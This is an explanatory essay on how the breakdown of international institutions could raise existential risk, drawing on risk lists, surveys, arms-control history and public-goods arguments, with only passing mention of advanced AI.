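# Global governance collapse as an existential risk, and how it could interact with advanced AI

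## What is global governance, and what would count as its collapse?

Global governance is the body of treaties, organisations, rules and practices that states and others use to manage shared affairs, such as nuclear weapons, epidemics and trade, without a world government. It collapses when international institutions lose the ability to make, monitor or enforce rules in several fields at once, even if they still formally exist. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and scholars of such risks ask whether governance collapse could contribute to a disaster of that size. Advanced AI complicates the question because weak institutions may leave a dangerous technology without effective control, and the technology may itself weaken or strengthen the institutions.

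### Governance without a government

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes world government as "all humankind united under one common political authority". No such authority exists. The United Nations (UN) cannot tax anyone, has no standing army, and relies on its members to carry out its decisions. The political scientists Rosenau and Czempiel (1992) call what exists instead "governance without government", in a book of that title. Rosenau wrote that government and governance both pursue goals through rules, but only government is backed by formal authority and police powers. Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global Governance*, describes governance as steering that can work through negotiation among equals as well as through command, so that many actors with different interests and unequal resources have to settle problems between them.

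The idea of global governance is much older than the term. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that individuals need a sovereign above them to escape misery, but that states need one less urgently because each already protects the livelihoods of its own subjects. He considered leagues of states with no higher power over them lawful and "profitable for the time they last".

Definitions of global governance disagree on whether it must serve the common good. *Global Governance* (Benedict, 2015) defines it as human interaction that regulates action worldwide "for the common good". The Commission on Global Governance, an international panel of the 1990s, defined it as all the ways in which people and institutions manage their common affairs (quoted in Weiss, 2000), which does not require the results to be good. The Commission's definition is more useful for studying risk, because Benedict's excludes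 harmful systems of global governance.

Benedict's list of the parts of global governance includes formal agreements and institutions as well as norms and informal mechanisms. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nuclear material has not gone missing from civilian plants. The World Health Organization is an institution with permanent staff, a budget and a yearly assembly of its members. The G20 is a less formal forum of major powers, with no founding charter or permanent secretariat. Its leaders meet once a year, and their agreements matter mainly because their countries produce most of the world's output. There is also an informal norm against using nuclear weapons. No state has used one in war since 1945, although the nuclear-armed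 states have never joined a treaty that bans such use outright.

Together, these institutions do four jobs. They make rules, for example by negotiating treaties. They monitor through reports and inspections, which is called verification when it lets parties check that others are keeping an agreement. They enforce rules, usually through sanctions, loss of benefits or public blame. They also coordinate a response when something goes wrong, even if nobody has broken a rule, for example by sharing virus samples and vaccines in an epidemic.

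Enforcement is usually the weakest of these. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer on peace, proposed a European federation whose members would all take up arms against any state that defied its decisions. Nothing so automatic exists today. The United Nations' *Multilateral System*, a public introduction to cooperation among states, says the system is "only as effective as Member States' commitment to it". The jobs can also fail separately. Monitoring worked in North Korea, at least at the start, when inspectors in the early 1990s found and reported discrepancies in the country's account of its nuclear material. Enforcement failed, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

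### Hazards, exposure, vulnerability and risk factors

Writers on catastrophe divide a risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is the thing that does the damage directly, such as a new respiratory virus. Exposure means the people and places the virus can reach, and it grows with every air route out of the city where the outbreak begins. Vulnerability is how badly those people suffer once the virus arrives. A population with no immunity and few hospital beds is more vulnerable than one with a vaccine in store.

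A risk factor is a condition that makes catastrophes from other hazards more likely or more severe without directly causing them. Suppose a government hides the first cases of a new virus because it expects trade bans if it reports them, and no working agreement protects countries that report early. The lack of an agreement doesn't cause the outbreak, but it may let the virus spread for several weeks before other countries know about it.

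A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious global harm from which humanity might still recover. The 1918 influenza pandemic, for example, killed perhaps 3 to 6 per cent of the world's population, and societies recovered. A virus would cause an existential catastrophe only if it killed everyone or left survivors permanently unable to rebuild.

Official lists of risks sometimes mix hazards with risk factors. The United Nations (2024) defines a global risk as "an event or condition" that would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity and the planet. Its report, based on a survey of 1,111 officials, experts and others in 136 countries, therefore includes both pandemics and the collapse of international institutions in a single list of 28 risks, ranked by a score that combines likelihood and severity. Institutional collapse came 27th, ahead only of events in space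 such as solar storms and asteroid impacts. But when asked what prevents better management of the 28 risks, respondents chose weak governance or coordination most often, 1,568 times compared with 1,388 for lack of political consensus.

These seemingly contradictory answers are consistent if respondents thought that weak institutions make other dangers worse, but the survey did not ask whether they thought so. "Weak governance" could also refer to national governments as well as international bodies. No such ranking can settle the harder problem of how to measure a risk factor's contribution.

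### Absent, decaying, collapsed or harmful

Governance failure is the wider term, and it covers several conditions that call for different remedies.

Sometimes governance for a problem never existed. Respondents to the UN survey rated how well prepared international institutions were for each risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave the lowest scores to space events (3.6) and to breakdowns in cybersecurity, the proliferation of armed and criminal groups outside state control, and related threats (about 3.9). The United Nations notes that international frameworks for space and cybersecurity remain underdeveloped. A disaster in one of these fields might be a failure of governance, but it would be odd to call it a collapse, because so little governance existed beforehand.

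Slow decay also differs from collapse, because decaying institutions still do part of their work and may recover. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) describes "multipolarity without multilateralism", meaning a world with several centres of power and less joint action among them, and cites growing evidence that the rules-based international order is in decline. Such a decline can continue for decades without the system ceasing to function.

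People often use the word "collapse" too early, when institutions are only decaying. The UN survey's definition of "Collapse of Multilateral Institutions" begins with the "weakening and degradation" of organisations and their collective action, which is a fair description of decay. Respondents who thought the institutions were losing influence and those who expected them to stop working altogether would have had to respond to the same item. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that 22 per cent of respondents expected this risk to do significant harm between 2040 and 2050.

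In the stricter sense, global governance collapses only if it stops functioning in several fields at once. It would count as collapse if weapons inspections, outbreak reporting and the settlement of trade disputes all stopped within a few years of each other and nothing replaced them. The end of one arms treaty would not be enough. There is no agreed threshold between these cases, so where to draw the line is a matter of judgement.

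Finally, governance can work and still do harm. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed rules for claiming territory in Africa without the participation of any African state. The rules had some success in managing rivalry among the powers, but they were a disaster for the people whose land was at stake. Immanuel Kant feared something similar on a world scale, a "universal despotism" that would end in "the graveyard of freedom". He also expected the laws of such a state to lose their force as its territory grew, until it fell into anarchy, so in his account oppression and collapse were two stages of one process. Repair is a sensible response when an institution is decaying, but repairing a harmful institution makes it do harm more efficiently.

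### The marks of collapse

Institutions can outlast their usefulness, so an observer needs to watch what states do. Four signs of collapse are fairly easy to see from outside: members leave, dues go unpaid, governments ignore rulings, and inspections stop. These correspond loosely to the jobs above. When members leave, the rules cover fewer states. Unpaid dues leave less money for the staff who monitor and coordinate, and ignored rulings show that enforcement no longer works. When inspections stop, the remaining parties can no longer tell who is complying, so each has a reason to hedge against cheating by the others.

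None of these marks proves much alone. The United States left UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, in 1984 and returned in 2003, and the agency kept working in between. Governments often pay their dues late. Inspections under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They had still not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and by then the pandemic no longer explained the stoppage. The marks become evidence of collapse when they persist, when they involve the members an institution most depends on, and when they appear in several fields together.

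An organisation's formal existence is a poor guide to whether it still works, because its members can stop using it without ever deciding to close it. Ignoring an institution may do a government less diplomatic harm than leaving, and the government keeps its seat in case the institution revives. Staff contracts and host cities' wish to keep the offices also discourage closure. The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, was founded in 1920. Japan and Germany announced their withdrawal in 1933, and the League failed to prevent the Second World War, but its members did not dissolve it until April 1946. Such cases are common enough that political scientists have counted them.

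A function can also fail inside an organisation that otherwise carries on. In December 2019 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, which hears appeals in trade disputes, no longer had enough members to take new cases because the United States had blocked appointments. A government that lost a ruling could then keep it from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody could hear. In 2020 the European Union and a number of other members agreed a substitute appeals procedure among themselves, so part of the function moved elsewhere. A measure of collapse would therefore need to include both damage inside surviving organisations and substitutes set up outside them.

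### Institutions, states and civilisation

The collapse of international institutions is different from the collapse of a state. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2021* lists "state collapse" and "multilateralism collapse" as separate long-term threats. The UN list also separates them, although it confusingly labels a government's failure to perform its basic functions "State Sovereignty Erosion". It has a further entry for the breakdown of international legal regimes.

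History shows that states and international institutions can fail separately. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, while the UN continued to function and sent missions there. In the 1930s the League of Nations lost influence while Germany and the Soviet Union grew stronger as states. Civilisational collapse is a third kind of failure, a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and economic capacity that a society depends on. It would probably bring down international institutions too, but those institutions could collapse without causing it. If the treaty system ended, farms, power stations and national governments would remain, at least at first.

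In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine what would make a disaster involving AI existential, and most of their reasoning also applies to the collapse of global governance. They argue that global disruption does not imply civilisational collapse, and that civilisational collapse does not imply extinction, because people live scattered across the world and depend on infrastructure to differing degrees. They recognise three existential endpoints: extinction, irreversible civilisational collapse, and the permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. Anyone arguing that governance collapse is an existential risk has to show how events would reach one of these endpoints, and evidence for an early step is not evidence for the later ones.

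They also give the bookkeeping. Let P(C) be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and let Q be the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, avoids all three endpoints. The existential risk that runs through the catastrophe is then

P(C) × (1 − Q).

To use invented figures, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 95 per cent chance of avoiding every endpoint afterwards would give an existential risk of 0.5 per cent. The total risk also includes existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. Global governance could affect both terms in the formula. Failed inspections might raise P(C), and the absence of anyone to coordinate relief and reconstruction might lower Q. A collapse that did both would increase the risk more than either change would alone.

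In one of the United Nations' scenarios for the years to 2050, which it presents as a tool for thought and not a forecast, states abandon their climate commitments and ice shelves collapse. By the end, cooperation between countries has broken down completely and life in many regions has become grim, though richer regions adapt and protect their gains. Nothing in the scenario indicates that humanity dies out or that the survivors could never recover, so as written it describes a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

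Permanence is the harder of these to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a collapse may last for centuries and still be recoverable, and that failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims lock-in, a state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse, therefore has to explain what would keep preventing recovery. Recovery also would not have to restore today's institutions. If the UN vanished for good but some other arrangement let people live, rebuild and govern themselves, the loss would not be existential.

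Humanity did without standing international organisations for almost all of its history. This is some evidence that it could do so again, but weaker than it looks, because for almost all of that time no state had nuclear weapons or could engineer a pathogen. Hobbes thought a world sovereign unnecessary because states could protect their own subjects, but a state acting alone may not be able to protect them from these hazards.

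## Who has classed governance failure as a catastrophic risk, and how?

When scholars first listed the ways humanity could lose its future, they treated governance mainly as something that might become too strong. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted 23 possible disasters into four groups. A "bang" is a sudden extinction. In a "crunch", people survive but never reach what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a far more advanced civilisation. In a "shriek", they reach it, but only in a narrow and undesirable version. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation gradually and permanently loses the things people value.

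World government appears in two of the groups, among the crunches as "Misguided world government or another static social equilibrium stops technological progress" and among the shrieks as "Repressive totalitarian global regime". Both disasters depend on the government being stable. Bostrom suggests that surveillance or mind-control technology might protect the government in the crunch from revolt. No entry covers the breakdown of international institutions.

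A lack of international order also appears in entries on other risks. Bostrom cites an argument that two rivals with molecular nanotechnology, including tiny self-copying machines, would enter an arms race in which each would gain by striking first. He adds that even if people foresee such a race, they may not build a security system in time to prevent it.

His main whimper also involves a failure of coordination. In this scenario, future minds can copy themselves quickly, and some spend part of their resources on activities such as play, which bring no competitive advantage. Minds that spend nothing on these activities gradually outgrow the ones that do. A society could prevent this by taxing the purely productive minds, but societies without the tax would then outcompete it. Bostrom concludes that the only way out may be a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of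 organisation, and one of his examples is a democratic world government. He therefore presents world government in the same essay as both a possible disaster and a possible way to avoid one.

His policy advice included a framework for international action, partly to share the costs fairly and partly because a few countries could go ahead with a dangerous technology that all the others had banned. He based the list and the rough ranking within each group on his own judgement, without a panel or survey. He thought it misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent, but called this a subjective opinion. He gave no separate figure for either form of world government.

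### The twelve risks of 2015

Thirteen years later, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015) listed "Future Bad Global Governance" as a separate risk, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish financial analyst László Szombatfalvy had founded in 2012, published the report. Pamlin managed the project for the Foundation. Armstrong, who wrote the chapter on the twelve risks, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed.

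The Foundation already had a position on governance. In the executive summary, it describes the greatest threats to humanity as problems that "appear insurmountable without an international body with decision-making mandate".

To qualify for the list, a risk had to be capable of "infinite impact", meaning that all human life ends, or that civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. Pamlin and Armstrong thought none of the twelve risks was likely to cause this directly, but each could cross an "infinite threshold", a level of damage that might lead first to the collapse of civilisation and later to infinite impact. Experts suggested the relatively quick death of two billion people as a provisional threshold. Elsewhere, Pamlin and Armstrong use a much looser criterion of two billion people "negatively affected". The difference matters for governance because lasting poverty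 is one of their main examples of bad governance, and they note that about two billion people were living in poverty.

The risks were chosen in three stages. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute led a review of the literature. The reviewers compiled 178 relevant books and reports and identified 40 publications that surveyed several global challenges. They then searched those they could obtain for mentions of 34 challenges. "Government failure" came up eight times, compared with 21 for climate change and 18 for nuclear war. The label does not distinguish national governments from international institutions, so the eight mentions are weak evidence of concern about global governance in particular.

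Next they reviewed the websites of 19 organisations working on several global challenges, and about a third covered government failure. Both stages were meant to keep only risks that might have infinite impact and that people could do something to reduce.

Finally, Pamlin and Armstrong discussed the list at two workshops in January 2014, one with risk experts at the Future of Humanity Institute and one with people from finance at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. The participants removed nothing and added one entry, "Global System Collapse". The group was small and drew heavily on the Institute. Pamlin and Armstrong thank 23 people for taking part or for advice on the economic side, and seven of them had posts or visiting positions there.

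### What the governance entry contained

Pamlin and Armstrong put governance in its own class, "global policy risk", alongside current, natural and emerging risks. They reserve it for problems "that arise almost exclusively from bad policy choices". The class consists of failures to solve major solvable problems, such as absolute poverty, and actions that make things worse, such as building a global totalitarian state.

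The entry also covered some related risks. The authors had considered a separate risk called "moral collapse of humanity", in which people develop in a direction that we would now find repellent, and they moved parts of it into this entry. They also decided that conflict over scarce resources could threaten humanity on a large scale only if there was also a system collapse or a governance disaster.

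The events they chose to illustrate the risk in 2013 are just as varied. One is Edward Snowden's disclosure of American surveillance programmes, which in their view showed that a component of totalitarianism was already feasible. Another is a fall in poverty in 18 of 22 countries studied. A third is a paper in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk should be a global priority. They write that if he was right, governments' general neglect of such risks could itself count as a governance disaster.

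Governance collapse in the strict sense has no clear place in this scheme and would fit partly under two entries. Under bad governance, it appears mostly as a consequence, since Pamlin and Armstrong consider a collapse of the world system the most direct way a governance disaster could kill large numbers of people. The other entry, Global System Collapse, covers the failure of the world's political, economic and financial system. Their concern there is systemic risk, in which parts that work well separately fail together because they are connected.

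They claim that every other risk on the list worsens governance disasters, which can in turn worsen every other risk. Bad governance would worsen climate change because countries would fail to coordinate, make nuclear war more likely by increasing conflict between nuclear powers, and weaken the response to a system collapse. They also expect a world already suffering serious damage to have less time for reflection and to become more polarised, which would make bad governance more likely.

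They found no earlier work on the relations among all twelve risks and assembled their overview from studies of particular links. The overview shows which risks might affect each other, but not how strongly.

The authors acknowledge a peculiar difficulty in reducing the governance risk. Most measures against any global risk result from governance decisions, so there may be nobody outside the system to correct it. They add that nations must coordinate to build any system of global governance, whether good or bad.

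### Probabilities, and two blanks

Pamlin and Armstrong collected the best estimates they could find for each risk. The figures cover the next 100 years, or 200 for climate change.

| Risk | Crossing the infinite threshold | Infinite impact |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme climate change | 5% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.005% |
| Global pandemic | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Ecological catastrophe | 0.5% | Not available |
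| Global system collapse | Not available | Not available |
| Major asteroid impact | 0.01% | 0.00013% |
| Super-volcano | 0.002% | 0.00003% |
| Synthetic biology | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Artificial intelligence | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Unknown consequences | 5% | 0.1% |
| Future bad global governance | Not available | Not available |

These numbers vary greatly in quality. The asteroid figures rest on a lot of good data, while those for AI came from a small group that included many AI enthusiasts. The authors called all the numbers very rough and expected some to change by orders of magnitude. They published them anyway, partly because they suspected that the lack of numbers was one reason such risks attracted little interest.

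Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the implied chance that a disaster past the threshold goes on to have infinite impact. For nuclear war this is 0.005 ÷ 5, or one in a thousand. For a pandemic it is one in 50,000, and the stated reason is that a disease leaves infrastructure and most of the ecosystem intact. The ratio plays roughly the same role as 1 − Q in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula.

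Politics also affects this ratio. Pamlin and Armstrong list twelve things that influence whether a disaster leads to collapse and extinction. Two of them are the political structures that exist after the disaster and after any collapse, so in their scheme governance affects the risks in the other rows of the table as well as its own.

They give several reasons for leaving the governance row blank. There is very little relevant data. Long-term political predictions are of doubtful use and prone to bias, especially where people hold strong values. The size of the harm also depends on values, because it is not obvious whether lasting poverty or global totalitarianism would be worse than billions of deaths.

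On likelihood, they mainly say that a failed global governance system would require "something extraordinary", because nations protect their sovereignty at almost any cost. This is reasonable for a world state, but it doesn't apply to the other half of their category, the failure to solve shared problems, which can continue without anything extraordinary happening.

Global System Collapse has no estimate either. The workshop participants agreed to include it even though little research could confirm its possible impact, and they wanted more work on which parts of the economic and political system could collapse with that impact. According to the authors, almost all existing research dealt with economic or geopolitical effects and left out human suffering.

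They describe the list in one place as risks for which peer-reviewed studies estimate the probability of infinite impact. Given these gaps, governance failure, system collapse and ecological catastrophe would not qualify.

### Later lists and surveys

The Global Challenges Foundation's latest list, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), no longer has an entry for governance. It covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. In the foreword, *Forward*, Orback (2026) calls them five of the biggest risks facing humanity today. Pandemics, super-volcanoes and AI outside military use have also lost the separate entries they had in 2015. The list gives no probabilities comparable to those of 2015. It rests on the judgement of the Foundation and of the specialists who wrote the articles on each risk, such as the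 head of the weapons of mass destruction programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

All five chapters now cover governance, each with an overview of the risk that describes the existing rules and their gaps. In the conclusion, three members of the Foundation's staff find the same weaknesses in most of the fields, including "ineffective governance, weak accountability and a lack of multilateral coordination". Governance is therefore both a vulnerability common to several hazards and the main remedy. The staff call the present system indispensable, though strained, and recommend more foresight and early warning, stronger international law, and a larger say for poorer countries.

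The Global Challenges Foundation contrasts how the world handles the risks from asteroids and from the climate. In January 2025 astronomers put the chance that an asteroid called 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 1.3 per cent. This was above the agreed 1 per cent threshold for an international warning, so the UN's space office notified every member state. Within a month, further observations had reduced the chance to 0.004 per cent. The Foundation considers the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents a far higher risk, and points out that no comparable procedure exists for it.

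The United Nations survey of 2024 treated governance as both a risk and a vulnerability. It listed institutional collapse among the risks, and weak governance was the obstacle respondents named most often. In the UN's "breakdown" scenario for 2050, the failure of cooperation is both a cause and a result of the disaster.

The World Economic Forum has used both approaches. Its 2021 report counted the collapse of multilateralism as a threat in its own right, while its 2026 report treats weak cooperation as the setting in which other risks develop, which makes it a vulnerability.

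The Forum's reports draw on a regular survey of experts and leaders from business, government, universities and civil society. According to Pamlin and Armstrong, respondents in 2014 scored an event's likelihood within ten years and its impact, each from 1 to 4, and decided for themselves what the numbers meant. Pamlin and Armstrong therefore classed the results as a record of perceived risk. They also noticed that ten years of these reports had paid little or no attention to unlikely events with very large effects. The UN's ranking also summarises opinions, so it calls for similar caution.

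The Global Governance Forum, a separate organisation that campaigns for UN reform, last published its Global Catastrophic Risk Index in 2025. Its website has a review by Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, which shares its title with the Foundation's report. They explain that the index uses case studies to compare how countries succeed or fail in reducing similar risks, and they mention no survey of experts. In this approach, governance is a vulnerability that can differ from country to country.

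Better governance is also the proposed remedy. Lopez-Claros and Miller write that both the index and the Foundation's report call for much more cooperation and accountability, and they recommend a revised UN Charter. The Foundation states in its report that it supports efforts to reform the Charter through the Global Governance Forum, so the two organisations' agreement is not independent.

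## By what steps could the breakdown of institutions raise existential risk?

The loss of rules, inspectors or funds could raise existential risk by letting a hazard start, spread or overwhelm the survivors.

### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's protection into layers that match those steps. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from happening at all. Response keeps it from growing to a global scale. Resilience allows enough people to survive a global catastrophe for humanity to recover. A hazard causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so for a given hazard and period

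p = c × g × e.

Here p is the probability of extinction, c is the probability that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The formula leaves out existential outcomes in which people survive, such as permanent tyranny.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues name bad global governance as a risk factor that weakens these defences. They don't quantify its effect, but invented figures show how it would work. Suppose a hazard has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, the catastrophe has a 10 per cent chance of becoming global, and a global catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of ending in extinction. The extinction risk is then 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000. If governance collapse multiplies the chance of failure at every layer by 1.5, the extinction risk is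 multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4.

| Layers weakened | Risk multiplied by | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.02% |
| One | 1.5 | 0.03% |
| Two | 2.25 | 0.045% |
| All three | 3.375 | 0.0675% |

The same relative change in c, g or e has the same effect on p, regardless of which layer fails more often.

The multiplier of 1.5 is only an assumption. With 1.1 at each layer, the risk would rise by a third, and with 2 it would be eight times as high. The calculation also assumes that each probability can increase by half, which is impossible for any probability above two-thirds. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, a global catastrophe is almost certain whatever institutions exist, so their collapse could worsen at most two of the layers. For total extinction risk to become 3.4 times as high, the same multipliers would have to apply to every hazard.

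Another assumption in the example, that collapse weakens every layer, may be wrong for resilience. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that growing specialisation and interdependence between countries may weaken resilience. If so, a breakdown that forced countries to rely more on themselves could lower e in the long run. If it multiplied c and g by 1.5 but halved e, the extinction risk would rise by only 12.5 per cent.

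They also do not model interactions between layers. In a pandemic, for example, travel restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment.

### Weapons without limits

When preventive measures such as arms limits and inspections end, a government may build extra weapons as a hedge, and its rival may respond in kind. A war between them could then be more destructive, and larger arsenals make it more likely that a war becomes a global catastrophe.

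The first step is already visible in nuclear arms control. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each, expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) points out that this left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades. It also mentions a reported informal deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

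Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main provisions for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the newspaper that the two sides were not talking. In late September, a Kremlin spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

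The American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Such a statement doesn't limit the arsenals or let anyone count them.

The Cold War shows how large such a build-up can get. The world's stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 300 in 1950 to over 64,000 in 1986, according to *Great power conflict*, a profile by the researcher Stephen Clare for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. But most of that growth came from rivalry and new technology, not from the lapse of an earlier treaty, so it is weak evidence that the end of New START will lead to a similar build-up. Cost also limits how much a state can build.

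Rules without inspections may restrain very little. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but kept developing biological weapons for decades, and the convention had no inspection system that could have exposed the programme. Accidental releases from Soviet facilities killed dozens of people.

### Protections that nobody pays for

Some protections benefit every country, including those that contribute nothing. Economists call these public goods, and they create a collective-action problem. Suppose each of ten countries can spend $1 billion on disease research, and each billion spent brings every country $300 million in benefits. If all ten pay, each spends $1 billion and receives $3 billion in benefits. But a country recovers only $300 million from its own billion, so it does better by not paying, whatever the others do. An institution can change this calculation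 with compulsory dues or penalties.

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN's disaster risk office, quotes Secretary-General António Guterres, who writes that the absence of such goods results in "global public 'bads'", or serious threats to human welfare.

The harm from losing an institution depends on how countries' efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the cases in 1983. In the table, x is one country's effort.

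| Safety depends on | Level of protection | Example | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total effort | The sum of all x | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Each country leaves the work to others |
| The weakest member | The smallest x | Eradicating a disease | One country cannot or will not do its part |
| One best effort | The largest x | Deflecting an asteroid | No capable country finds it worth the cost |

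The ten countries in the example face a total-effort problem. If one stops paying, protection declines but doesn't disappear.

When every country's safety depends on the weakest one, a single failure can undo the others' work. Smallpox vaccination in rich countries could not eradicate the disease while it circulated in poor ones. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, after the World Health Organization led a campaign that reached the countries least able to eliminate the disease alone. Without such a body, a rich country cannot make up for a gap elsewhere by spending more at home. If money for laboratories runs out in one poor country, a new virus may spread there unnoticed and reach other countries on flights.

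A best-effort protection needs global governance least. In 2022 NASA changed an asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it, without waiting for a treaty. An institution could still help decide who acts and who pays, especially if a failed deflection might move the point of impact from one country to another.

The incentive not to pay is easy to show in theory, but countries do not always follow it. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) cautions that this kind of reasoning has important limits and can encourage the selfish behaviour it describes. The paper cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who documented communities that managed shared pastures and fisheries without a ruler to enforce the rules. It is much less certain that a couple of hundred states could cooperate in this way on pandemics.

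### Warnings that arrive late

An institution that collects and shares information also gives people more time to respond, so losing its warnings mainly weakens the response layer. If the number of infections doubles every five days, a three-week delay in the warning means about 18 times as many cases when the response begins (2^(21/5) ≈ 18). Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that early action is far more effective against anything that grows exponentially, and that a disease with a long incubation period can spread widely before anyone recognises the danger.

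The arithmetic is correct, but an institution provides the extra time only if governments report what they know. An agreement that punished countries for outbreaks could delay warnings because, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues observe, blaming countries for a risk also gives them a reason to hide it.

Missing information can also start an arms build-up. According to 80,000 Hours, analysts early in the Cold War wrongly believed that the Soviet nuclear arsenal was larger and more effective than the American one and that the gap was growing. Their error helped drive the nuclear arms race.

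Satellites can now count missile silos without anyone's permission, so the end of inspections would not return the world to that state of ignorance. But satellites cannot show how many warheads are on each missile, which New START inspectors could check.

### Crises without channels

In a crisis, governments have to interpret each other's actions quickly. If they have no trusted way to communicate and no mediator, an accident may look like an attack, and each military precaution may provoke another.

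On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace near the North Pole. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and nuclear-armed American fighters took off to protect it. The U-2 pilot noticed the mistake and turned back before the fighters met. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy to ask whether the flight was a provocation.

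Letters between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and the following year their governments set up a direct line. U Thant, the UN's acting secretary-general, also sent both men proposals during the crisis.

The U-2 incident is good evidence that an accident can bring nuclear powers close to fighting. It is weaker evidence about the value of communication channels, because it ended when the pilot corrected his course, not through a message or a mediator. Nor was it a case of institutional collapse, since the direct line had not yet been built. Nobody can rerun the crisis with better communications, or with none, to see how much they matter.

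Institutions also cannot address every cause of war. 80,000 Hours lists five causes that the economist Chris Blattman proposed in 2022. Leaders may start a war because others will bear its costs, or because they want revenge or glory. They may be uncertain about a rival's strength or misjudge its intentions. In a commitment problem, a country whose power is growing cannot convince a rival that it will honour today's bargain once it is stronger. Inspections and regular talks could plausibly reduce uncertainty and misjudgement, but they would do little to restrain a leader who expects to profit personally from war.

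### Relief and recovery

After a disaster, countries may protect themselves in ways that make it worse for others. For example, Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when world food prices jump, trade restrictions usually push them higher still. India, Vietnam and other exporters restricted rice exports in 2007 and 2008, and the export price of Thai rice roughly tripled within months, even though the world harvest was large.

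A volcanic eruption or nuclear war that actually ruined harvests would put far more pressure on governments to keep food at home. Importing countries could then face famine even if the world still had enough food to feed them. The early steps of this chain are well documented. But the World Trade Organization was working normally in 2008 and did not stop the export restrictions, so an institution's survival does not guarantee a better response.

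Recovery would then depend on whoever still had resources. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States spent about $150 billion in today's money on rebuilding western Europe after the Second World War. 80,000 Hours estimates that reconstruction after a much larger war could cost tens of trillions of dollars, with fewer intact economies left to pay for it. The Marshall Plan was mainly the policy of one rich state, which suggests that large-scale recovery does not always need a global organisation, but it requires at least one willing donor that has escaped serious damage.

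*No Place to Hide?* compares how well different parts of the world could withstand nuclear war, pandemics, large eruptions, cyberattacks and several other disasters. No location is resilient to all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios but would still need international cooperation and trade. Isolation and self-sufficiency are also among the main sources of resilience, so a country that depends little on others would suffer less from governance collapse. But few countries could manage for long without imported fuel, medicines or spare parts.

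### Failures that reinforce one another

One failure can remove the protection against another. In 1977 a bomb at an airport in the Canary Islands forced many aircraft to divert to nearby Tenerife. The parked planes blocked the usual route to the runway, so airliners had to taxi along the runway. Two of them collided in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this case to illustrate how two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would alone.

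Disputes in one area also disrupt cooperation in others. 80,000 Hours cites two cases from 2022. China withdrew from climate talks with the United States because of a dispute over Taiwan, and the Russian delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine.

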